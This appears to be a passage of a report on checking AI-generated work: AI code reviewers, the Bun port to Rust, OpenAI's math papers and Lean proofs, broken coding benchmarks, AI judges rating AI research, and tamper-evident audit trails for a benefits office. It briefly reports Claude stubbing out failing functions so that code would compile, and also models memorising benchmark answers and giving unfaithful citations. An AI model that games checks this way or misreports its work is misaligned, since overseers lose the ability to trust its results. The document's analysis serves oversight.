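Shared misses can also make the checking look better than it is. If two checkers independently find 16 of the 20 errors each, they will have about 12.8 in common. The office could estimate the total as 16 × 16 ÷ 12.8 = 20, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. But if both checkers miss the same four errors, they will find the same 16. The formula would then give a total of 16, and the office would wrongly conclude that it had found every error.

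Planted errors can show how often two checkers miss the same errors. If each misses 20 of 100 planted errors, they should both miss about four of the same ones by chance, so 12 shared misses would suggest a common weakness. The office would probably do better to combine checks that fail for different reasons, such as an AI reader and a payroll comparison, than to buy a second AI reader.

### How much an AI reviewer catches

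Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and estimated that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

The reviewer would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind the incidents. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most, and preventing a third of the incidents would be a real gain. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code. The reviewer may do worse on code that Claude wrote, if it tends to overlook the same things as Claude.

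A detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Suppose the office's AI checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct drafts. On an average day it flags 16 wrong drafts and 49 correct ones. The ten reviewers can read all 65 carefully in a combined 13 hours and still have time for 335 of the unflagged drafts. If they notice 80% of the errors in what they read, they will stop about 14 wrong decisions a day, compared with 6.4 if they read 400 randomly chosen drafts.

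That is a large improvement, even though the checker misses one error in five. But if it also wrongly flagged half of the correct drafts, the reviewers would have 506 flagged drafts to read and time for only 400.

### Porting Bun

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes using Claude to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the peak, and added more than a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

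He combined several kinds of check. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run, rejects code with certain memory errors that had caused many of Bun's crashes. For those errors it works somewhat like a proof checker, except in code marked "unsafe", which makes up about 4% of the new version. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change and were told to assume it was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, which removes one source of shared error, although all the copies were still the same model.

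The most independent check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains more than 60,000 tests and makes about 1.4 million comparisons on Linux. The team already used these tests for the old version, and the tests work whatever language Bun is written in, so Claude could not lower the standard by writing easier ones. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. He personally confirmed that they were actually running and read a lot of the new code beside the original.

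Human supervision mattered because an AI can satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but do nothing useful. He changed the instructions and told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The port passed the whole test suite on six platforms but still introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now did not. In one, Claude had put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the feature worked in the developers' version but failed in some cases for users. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Nineteen regressions seems a good result for a change of this size, though the number includes only the faults somebody noticed.

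Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so outside confirmation is valuable. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found an unreleased version of Bun inside it. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already using the port, but it does not show that the port is correct. Sumner also quotes Prisma, a company that had previously suffered memory leaks and connection failures, tested the new version against them, and found that the new version handled them.

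### Mathematics with and without a certificate

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. For the rest, readers had to rely on OpenAI or check the argument themselves.

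OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the faulty step.

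Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. If the experts found it first, OpenAI's own checks had missed an error that specialists could find within a day.

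Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, out of the roughly 4,000 it attempted. Those failures could help readers judge how often the model produces a convincing argument that is wrong.

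Some specialists could not confirm the papers by reading them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the release, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". This apparent conflict between the two models' outputs gives an expert a reason to look at that result first, but it does not settle which model is right.

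OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain faults. In August, it had published ten results with complete Lean proofs and taken responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) notes that those proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean. On the duty account, OpenAI would be right to treat the two sets of results differently, since a company should vouch for what it has checked and label the rest. But labelling leaves the checking to mathematicians, who received hundreds of papers at once without asking for them.

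### What Lean cannot compare

A person still has to confirm that a complete formal proof proves what its author says it does. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A mathematician who trusts the paper because Lean accepted the code could therefore be relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

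One dispute in physics is about which theorem was proved. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and presented this as part of another famous problem with a million-dollar prize. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the code proves something weaker. Under the official description of the problem, this kind of existence proof counts only if the author also establishes further properties of the theory, and Woit says OpenAI has not done so.

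Woit is a hostile critic, but his objection doesn't depend on a mistake by Lean, since someone can accept every line of the proof and still reject the announcement. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he describes the committee's assessment of the pure Yang-Mills material as mainly a check that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. People still have to make that comparison, and so far it has required specialists.

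### When the tests are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test of whether AI can fix real software bugs. It gives a model the code and a description of a bug, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500.

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests required details missing from the description. One test failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, although a correct fix could name the function differently or do without it.

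That makes about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the 500. A model that had not seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84%. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or the original fixes from its training, so a higher score could mean that a model remembers more of the test.

The audit covered only problems that a model had trouble solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other problems. It was also more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. OpenAI benefits if a failure turns out to be the fault of the test rather than the model, but it also told other developers to stop reporting scores that made every developer's models look better than they were.

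OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the AI's analysis.

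The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. If the engineers were right, the AI-assisted review missed at least 49 broken tasks, or about a fifth. At most 37 of the filter's 286 flags, or 13%, were false alarms. The two reviews also disagreed about what was wrong. Where the agents assigned a type of flaw, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

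The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. An AI reviewer that struggles to notice what a test fails to cover has much the same problem as the reviewers in Litvak's experiment, who had trouble with omissions.

Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. A separate audit of the whole set, in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits used different definitions, but both found too many faults for a failed test to prove bad work. A pass could also mislead, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI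 coding test is broken*.

An organisation's own tests may be better than a public benchmark because its staff know what the software should do, or worse because few organisations pay five engineers to check each test.

### AI research that AI rates

Research has fewer checks of the kind Sumner had. Anthropic measures some of its progress by having Claude judge coding sessions. A session counts as successful if Claude decides that the AI clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude has probably improved a lot, but a user who overlooks a mistake will not correct it, and Claude may then count the session as a success.

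In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result shows that the judge did not always favour AI, but not how often it was right. To measure that, researchers would have to rate the same suggestions without knowing which came from a model.

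In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company noted that its own models made the ratings. The work and most of the evidence are inside Anthropic, so outsiders cannot easily check the figure. If the rating model is too generous to work that resembles its own, the measured share will be too high, and it could rise simply because Claude does more of the work.

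A numerical score can replace the judge for some research. Anthropic gave Claude-based agents the problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Despite the near-maximum score, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products.

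In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors, who were best placed to judge, to assess the results. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering in two case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

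Two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, and authors may judge a machine harshly when it answers their own question differently. But these authors knew the subject and had no stake in Claude's success rate. Their verdict suggests that competent engineering is a poor guide to whether research is sound. An automated check that only confirms the code runs would have missed whatever they objected to.

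### Who has to be trusted

Organisations have good reasons to automate any check they can define exactly, even if the software misses some errors. Software can repeat Bun's 1.4 million comparisons after every change, which no workforce could do by hand. It can apply the same standard to the thousandth draft of the day, when Mitchell and colleagues would expect a person's attention to have faded. A sceptic can also rerun a published proof or test instead of trusting someone else's report of the result.

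But the organisation then has to trust whoever wrote the definition. Suppose a programmer enters the wrong rule for overtime pay. The recalculation will approve drafts with the same mistake and flag the correct ones, every day, until somebody questions the program. One careless reviewer affects at most a tenth of the drafts, while a faulty rule affects every claim with overtime. Reviewers who see the program reject correct drafts may also start to doubt their own knowledge of the rules.

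The three accounts differ on who should prevent this and how. On the duty account, the reviewer who signs a draft should know what the software compared and should not claim to have checked more. On the organisational account, the office should set aside time for people to test the checker, instead of using all the hours it saves to take in more claims. On the control account, the programmer is responsible for the rule, the head of the office for having someone else examine it, and the provider for telling the office when an update might change the checker's results.

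The office could test the program on old claims after every change to the rules or the software, as with new versions of the AI. A second person should work out the expected payments from the law, without seeing the program. If the drafting AI and the AI checker come from the same provider, one update could make both misread the same payslip, which makes the payroll comparison more valuable. If a version of the program has applied a wrong rule for a month, the office will need to know which of its 20,000 decisions that version approved.

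## What records are needed to trace an error

If a version of the AI proves faulty, the office can list the decisions that version approved only if it recorded the version with each decision at the time. It can't reliably recover this by running the AI again later, because the same input can produce a different draft. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 repeats of one prompt, even on the setting meant to remove randomness. The testers got 1,000 identical answers after changing the software that runs the model, but an office that rents its AI usually can't make that change, so it needs its systems to write an audit trail as they work.

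### The record of one decision

Suppose a woman complains in April that the office refused her claim because of income she does not have. Her March payslip shows monthly pay of €1,300, but the refusal letter listed €3,900. A useful record of the decision would look something like this.

| What the office records | Entry for her refusal | What it helps the office find out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Decision 8214, claim 5530 | Which other entries concern her |
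| Model and version | Drafting model 4.2, payslip reader 7 | Whether an update came before the error |
| Instructions | Refusal template 12, rules of 1 January | Whether someone had changed the wording or the rules |
| Sources the AI received | March payslip, household form | What the AI could have known |
| Tool actions | Read "€3,900" as monthly pay, compared it with the €2,000 limit | Where the wrong figure entered |
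| Edits | None | Whether a person changed the draft |
| Approver and time | Reviewer F, four minutes, payslip not opened | What checking took place |
| Later uses | Letter to claimant, income figure sent to housing support | Who else relied on the error |

Software can fill in nearly all of this automatically. Contributors had to add the Linux kernel's tag for AI-assisted code by hand, and few did.

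*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that would record how the organisation chose, tested, installed and changed its AI, as well as what the AI then did. Each entry has a time, an actor, a type of event and identifiers for the model, the data and the installation.

The trail also records three kinds of human decision. An approval shows who allowed something, such as a new version, and for what use. A waiver shows who allowed a normal check to be skipped, and for how long. An attestation shows who vouched for a fact, such as the completeness of a test. If the head of the office installed payslip reader 7 without the usual test on old claims, a waiver would show that he chose to skip the test. Without these entries, the trail would show which reviewer approved the refusal but not who approved the software.

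Ojewale and his colleagues wrote a small software library to show that developers can add such a trail to existing systems with little extra code. They have not tested it in a working organisation, and they call for field experiments on whether a trail changes how people behave.

### How linked entries reveal tampering

Every entry about the refusal includes its decision number, 8214, and every entry about the payslip reader includes the reader's version. Staff can search for the decision number to find the history of that case, or for the version to find everything that version did. This works only if all the office's systems use the same names. If one system records the version as "reader 7" and another as "PR-7.0", a search for either name will miss entries.

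Links can also expose gaps. If a letter has no matching approval, either someone sent it without approval or the system failed to record one. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk uses could require an approval entry before any installation.

To make altered entries detectable, they use hashes. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the one before:

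hash of entry n = SHA-256(contents of entry n, hash of entry n − 1).

SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating hashes. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting word.

Suppose entry 500 shows that a reviewer spent four minutes on a draft, and a manager changes this to twelve. The contents no longer match the entry's hash. If she replaces that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so she would also have to recalculate the hash of every later entry. If she deletes entry 500, entry 501 refers to a hash that no longer exists. A program that recalculates the hashes will report where the first mismatch occurs.

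But someone who controls the file can recalculate the whole chain. They can also delete the last hour's entries, leaving a shorter chain in which every hash still matches. Ojewale's team suggests digital signatures and outside time-stamping services as stronger protection. A simpler precaution is to send the day's last hash to an auditor every evening. If anyone later rewrites that day's entries, the chain will no longer produce the hash the auditor holds.

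A chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, an entry that was false from the start, or a change made to data before the chain existed. Ozturk and Aydiner report that 7,230 stored pieces of text all matched their hashes, but the hashes came from text that was already in storage, so the result does not show whether anyone had altered the text before it was hashed.

### From one refusal to 80

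To find out why the woman was refused, the office works backwards from the letter. The €3,900 came from the payslip reader, so an investigator opens the payslip and finds that figure printed beside her March pay. The reader had taken the wrong column, which shows her total for January to March, three times her monthly income.

The office had installed version 7 shortly before the error, so the update may have caused it. But an audit trail shows the order of events, not their causes, as Ojewale and his colleagues acknowledge. The investigator therefore runs the same payslip through versions 6 and 7. If version 6 reads €1,300 and version 7 reads €3,900, and other payslips with this layout show the same pattern, the update is very probably the cause. She can run this test only if someone kept a working copy of version 6.

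Next she works forwards. The office has processed 12,000 drafts in the twelve working days since the update, and 95 of them relied on payslips with this layout. Reviewers corrected 15 before they went out, which leaves 80 decisions to check. At twelve minutes each, that takes 16 hours. If the office had recorded the reader's version but not the payslip's layout, it would have had to reopen all 12,000, which would take its ten reviewers 30 working days.

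Suppose 48 of the 80 refusals turn out to be wrong. The other 32 claimants earned too much on either figure, so the office was right to refuse them, but their files still contain a false income. The "later uses" entries show that housing support received the false figure for 20 of the 80 households and cut payments to seven. Two of those seven were among the 32 correctly refused. An investigator who followed only the wrong refusals would have missed those two, so the office needs the full list before it can reverse anything.

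Nine reviewers had made the 15 corrections, each time reducing an income to a third of the AI's figure. Most had done so only once or twice, and each may have taken the error for an isolated slip. A weekly search for repeated edits might have exposed the fault before the woman complained.

The search finds only cases that fit the investigator's description of the fault. If version 7 also confuses totals on other layouts, those decisions will not be among the 95. She should therefore examine a random sample of the rest. If she finds no such misreading in 300, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about 1%, so there could still be up to about 120 more.

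### What a bank or a clinic would look for

Ojewale and colleagues use two invented cases to show what investigators would need. In one, a bank's AI assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer, and the bank later tells him that the mortgage does not suit his income and risk profile. The bank needs to know which version of the assistant and which instructions were in use that day, whether anyone had made an emergency change, and who had approved it. In many organisations these facts are spread across test records, configuration files and emails. An audit trail would put them in order, but the bank would still have to interview staff and analyse the conversation to learn why the advice was bad.

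In the other case, a health system's patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Doctors had written many of the affected notes with an AI assistant. The trail could show when the assistant's template changed and how often doctors accepted its drafts with few edits. Somebody would still have to read the patients' charts to find the missing recommendations, because an omission leaves no entry in the trail. The US Department of Veterans Affairs could not identify AI-drafted notes at all, and even a single field marking them would have helped.

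A deployer's trail may also stop at the provider. If the provider changes a model but keeps its name, the office's version field will stay the same even though the model behaves differently. Ojewale and his colleagues propose that each company publish signed references to entries in its private log, with a few harmless details such as version numbers. An outsider could then confirm how the two companies' records connect without reading trade secrets. On the control account, the provider should disclose changes to the model, because only the provider knows about them. The office could make this a condition of its contract.

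### Real numbers in the wrong place

The €3,900 was a real number with the wrong meaning. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) looked for errors like this in research papers by AI agents. In the benchmark they studied, nine agents each attempted fifteen research problems, and an AI judge passed 21 of the 135 submissions for research integrity. The benchmark had kept the agents' working files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number.

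They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and excluded 45 that were settings or not really claims. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the result that the paper described, 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, and six had no source there. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for computing overhead, but in the files 1.57 was a time in seconds. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or credited a new method with the score of the method it was meant to beat.

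Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong source, after adjusting for how they chose the sample. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automated checker had approved, so the 53 unsupported numbers out of 211 are not an error rate for AI papers.

They conclude that misattribution is more common than invention in this benchmark, but one of their tests makes that less certain. When they altered numbers slightly to make sure each was wrong, 88% still matched something in the agents' files, so an invented number could easily look like a misattributed one. The study better supports a narrower claim, that finding a number somewhere in the files is almost no evidence that a paper used it correctly.

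When a number in the paper matches a stored result, their checker compares the words around the number with the result's label, then repeats the comparison for up to ten nearby false values. It certifies the number only if the words match well enough and the real value scores higher than every false one. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the checker did not certify it.

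Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers in the final test. Most of the numbers it left uncertified were also traceable, so an organisation that treated them all as false would be wrong more often than not. An AI model that saw the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. The two worked best together. On numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

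Alfaqeeh's team recommends storing results under clear labels and having software insert them into the report, so that the AI does not retype them. The office could do the same by having its letters take income from a field labelled "monthly pay". This would stop the drafting model from mixing up two figures. It would not have helped the woman, because the payslip reader would have put €3,900 in that field, and her letter would still have been wrong even though the figure could be traced.

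### Finding the evidence after an update

By the time someone questions an AI's answer, the documents it drew on may have changed. Ozturk and Aydiner's Knowledge Layer Model specifies a record that would accompany each answer. The record would link individual claims to particular versions of their sources and list what the system could not assess, and why.

They propose two tests of whether the evidence survives. In a restoration test, a reviewer uses the record to retrieve the exact documents behind an answer and confirms that their versions and hashes match. A newer edition does not count. In a re-derivation test, the reviewer runs the recorded question through the old configuration and checks whether it selects the same documents. The reviewer does both tests soon after the answer and again after an update. Answers whose records lack the necessary details stay in the total, so if a reviewer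 restores the evidence for 70 answers out of 100, fails for 10 and cannot assess 20, the score is 70%.

Suppose the income limit rises from €2,000 to €2,200 in May. A reviewer who follows the link in an April refusal may open the May rules and wrongly conclude that a claimant with an income of €2,100 should have qualified. Keeping the old rules prevents this and costs little. Re-derivation also requires the old search index, software and settings, which would cost far more to keep. The office would need these mainly to explain why the AI had failed to find a document.

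Ozturk and Aydiner have not run either test, so they have no evidence yet that their system can restore anything after an update. They do report several failures in systems they built. Both work for the organisation that develops the software, and nobody outside it has repeated their experiments, but they had little reason to exaggerate the failures of their own systems.

In one experiment, the search step found a passage containing the answer for 221 of 250 questions. The next step, which trims material to fit the model's input, removed that passage in 118 of those cases. A log of retrieved sources would have listed documents whose key passage the model never received. After a repair, the passage reached the model every time, though the experiment did not test whether the answers improved. The office should therefore record what the AI received as well as what its search found.

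Another failure involved a score that rated how well a source supports a claim by the words they share. Claims that contradicted their sources scored 0.89 on average, while supported claims scored 0.78. Changing a single number can make a claim contradict its source while leaving nearly all its words in place. For example, a letter that wrongly gives the woman's monthly income as €3,900 shares almost every word with a correct letter.

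Ozturk and Aydiner also checked one record from the live system. Its signature was valid, but it failed three other checks, and two more could not produce a result. An auditor who had checked only the signature would have accepted an unsatisfactory record.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

A trail may contain the AI's explanation for its answer, but this may not describe what produced the answer. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a 2025 study by Wallat and others in which up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had apparently added a source to a claim it had reached some other way. Such a source may still help a reviewer check whether the claim is true, but it could mislead an investigator trying to find out why the AI made it.

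She can learn more by changing the source and seeing whether the answer changes. Ozturk and Aydiner did this in five cases, and all five answers followed the altered source, but five is a very small number and they did not complete the rest of the experiment. The investigator could give the AI a copy of the woman's claim with an income of €1,300 and have it draft several new decisions. If it still refused the claim, the misread payslip would not be the whole explanation. The trail should keep the AI's stated reason separate from the list of what it received, because only the list is a factual record.

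### Records in a small business

Few small firms have anyone to build a hash chain. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Most dealt with clients directly, and 12 owned or had founded their firms. They often found it easy to get a draft from AI but harder to make it safe to send.

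Abdulhamid and colleagues call this "release work". It includes checking a draft against professional standards, finding sources when the AI's references fail, and deciding which tasks not to give to AI. One person can do all of it. A legal advocate, for example, used AI when stuck on a contract clause and then rewrote the whole clause. A financial consultant said two-hour tasks now took 30 to 40 minutes, though the drafts still needed revision.

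Finding a new source for an AI's claim protects the client if the source supports it. But it doesn't show where the AI got the claim, so it won't help the firm find out why the tool keeps making the same mistake. To protect the client and help the firm trace errors, a worker could keep a dated note that names the tool, includes the prompt and original draft, and lists the source she used for each important fact. Emailing the final version to the client also creates a copy outside her control.

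The interviews took place within a year of ChatGPT's release, and the researchers recruited only people who already used AI regularly. The interviews cannot show how common these practices are or how many errors they catch.

### Whom to blame or what to fix

The record of the woman's refusal shows that Reviewer F approved it after four minutes without opening the payslip. An investigator looking for someone to blame could stop there, but one looking for a shared cause would also find that all ten reviewers had approved some of the 80 refusals, and that each had 100 drafts to read that day. Similarly, Alfaqeeh and colleagues think fabrication calls for sanctions and misattribution for better record-keeping.

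An office that had only one of these purposes in mind would keep different records.

| | To decide who is responsible | To find a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The disputed ones | All of them, including correct ones |
| People | Names of the reviewer, the manager who set the quota and whoever approved the software | A code for each reviewer, with that day's workload |
| Time | Minutes this reviewer spent on this draft | Typical minutes per draft at different workloads |
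| Edits | Whether this reviewer corrected the figure | Which figures reviewers keep correcting |
| Software | Who allowed the new version, and what they knew | Version, instructions and type of document |

Correct decisions help in finding the cause of an error because they can be compared with the wrong ones. Version 7 handled all 48 wrong refusals, but it also handled every other decision in those twelve days, so this alone is weak evidence that it caused them. The payslip layout stands out because 60% of the decisions issued on the basis of it (48 of 80) were wrong, compared with about 2% of the office's drafts overall.

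The duty account needs the reviewer's name and a statement of what he checked. The organisational account needs workloads, staffing and reading times. The control account needs both, plus a record of who could have changed each. Software logs a reviewer's clicks automatically, but a manager may set the quota in a meeting where nobody takes notes. A trail of clicks alone will make the reviewer look more responsible than he was, so the office should record the manager's decisions as carefully as the reviewer's.

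The office can keep one full record and restrict who sees which parts. People searching for a shared cause would see codes instead of names, and would have to give a reason to look up a name. The system can also log who looked, as Ojewale and his colleagues suggest for exports from the trail. With only ten reviewers, though, colleagues could often guess who a code stands for. If reviewers expect managers to use the trail against them, they may stop adding notes such as "second page unreadable", which could have led the office to the fault.

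### How much to keep, and for how long

If each decision produces twelve entries, the office logs 12,000 a day. Reading them at five seconds each would take nearly 17 hours, more than a fifth of the time its reviewers have to check drafts. Ojewale and colleagues expect some systems to produce millions of records, which only software could search and summarise. The office therefore has to decide in advance what the software should look for, such as three reviewers making the same correction in a week, or refusals rising after an update. If it has an AI summarise the log instead, it will have to check the summary too.

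Detailed logs also put people's privacy at risk. The woman's record contains her income and household, and Reviewer F's shows how fast he worked and when he took breaks. Ojewale's team warns that logging should not become a justification for surveillance. They recommend keeping as little personal content as possible and storing hashes or summaries instead of full text. But a hash of the payslip can only confirm that a copy is unchanged, so it could not have shown the investigator that €3,900 was a three-month total.

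The office could store the payslip once, under strict access, and put only its identifier and hash in the trail, so that it could delete the payslip when the law requires without breaking the chain. Reading times are harder to decide about, because they can also protect staff. A log of 100 drafts in an eight-hour day is good evidence that a reviewer did not have twelve minutes for each.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under the Act, providers and deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Both requirements start on the same dates as the Act's oversight duties, probably 2 December 2027 for the office.

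Six months may be too short a time for the office to keep its logs. If it reviews each payment once a year, it may not discover an overpayment that began in April until the following April, six months after it could have deleted the logs. The office should base the retention period on how long its errors usually go unnoticed and how long claimants have to appeal, and it should be able to justify keeping personal data for that long.

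## Whether wrong decisions can be reversed

After the office traces its 48 wrong refusals, it still has to correct them. An error that staff can undo the same afternoon usually does little harm, so if the office could always reverse its mistakes that quickly, it would have good reason to check less beforehand.

An office can reverse a wrong decision only if somebody notices the error, the office knows what the error affected, and it can afford to reverse those effects. Suppose it notices half of its wrong decisions, can trace the effects of 90% of those, and can fully reverse 80% of the ones it traces. It would then correct 36% of its errors (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8), or about 7 of the day's 20 errors. The other 13 would go uncorrected, even though the head of the office could truthfully say that most decisions are reversible.

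### What counts as undoing

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. The person or AI agent undoing the change must already have the power to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A decision to refuse a claim, for example, fails the last condition once the claimant has read the refusal letter.

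Waghmare and Sufi used these ideas to sort 536 tools that AI agents can call, such as commands for editing a file or sending a message. They classed 333 as having nothing to undo. Of the other 203, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible class, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, and of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were more pessimistic. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

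### Three kinds of rollback

Agents that keep memories, permissions and unfinished tasks between sessions can carry an error forward for months. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to such agents and distinguishes three operations that researchers call rollback.

| Kind of rollback | What it does | Example in the office |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Reverts something the agent has stored | Staff delete a false income from the agent's memory |
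| Workflow | Unwinds a task that is partly finished | The agent has created a payment record but not yet sent the letter, and staff cancel both |
| External effect | Undoes something already done in the outside world | Staff recover a payment that has reached the wrong account |

Correcting the agent's memory is the easiest of these, but it does not help a woman who has already received a refusal. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's working context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which they can only partly reverse.

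Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works (6%) offered any form of rollback. None from before 2025 did, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. They think 27 is probably too high a count for rollback of external effects, the kind that matters most. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored data went bad, or what it cost.

The survey attributes the rarity of recovery tools partly to what researchers choose to build and measure. Most work concerns storing and retrieving information. Few systems record which stored facts led to each action. Without that record, nobody can list the actions to undo when a fact proves false. Benchmarks test whether an agent acted correctly, but seldom whether anyone could repair a wrong action. Some storage methods also keep no earlier version to restore. The survey covers research and does not claim to be complete,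 so companies may have recovery tools that it missed.

### Checkpoints, versions and delays

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it is simple but removes everything that happened afterwards. If the office restored Monday evening's copy of its database on Thursday evening, it would lose all 3,000 decisions made in those three days, of which about 60 would be wrong and 2,940 right.

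Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in small experiments with text files. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Software that merged the versions kept the later edits if they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

Ding and colleagues describe research showing that an agent restored to a checkpoint may also resend a request, so a claimant could get the same payment twice. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record of outside actions that restoring the agent doesn't erase.

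Versioned data is better suited to correcting individual cases because the database keeps every earlier value of a record with its date. Staff can restore one claimant's income without changing anyone else's, but they still have to recalculate any decision that used the wrong value.

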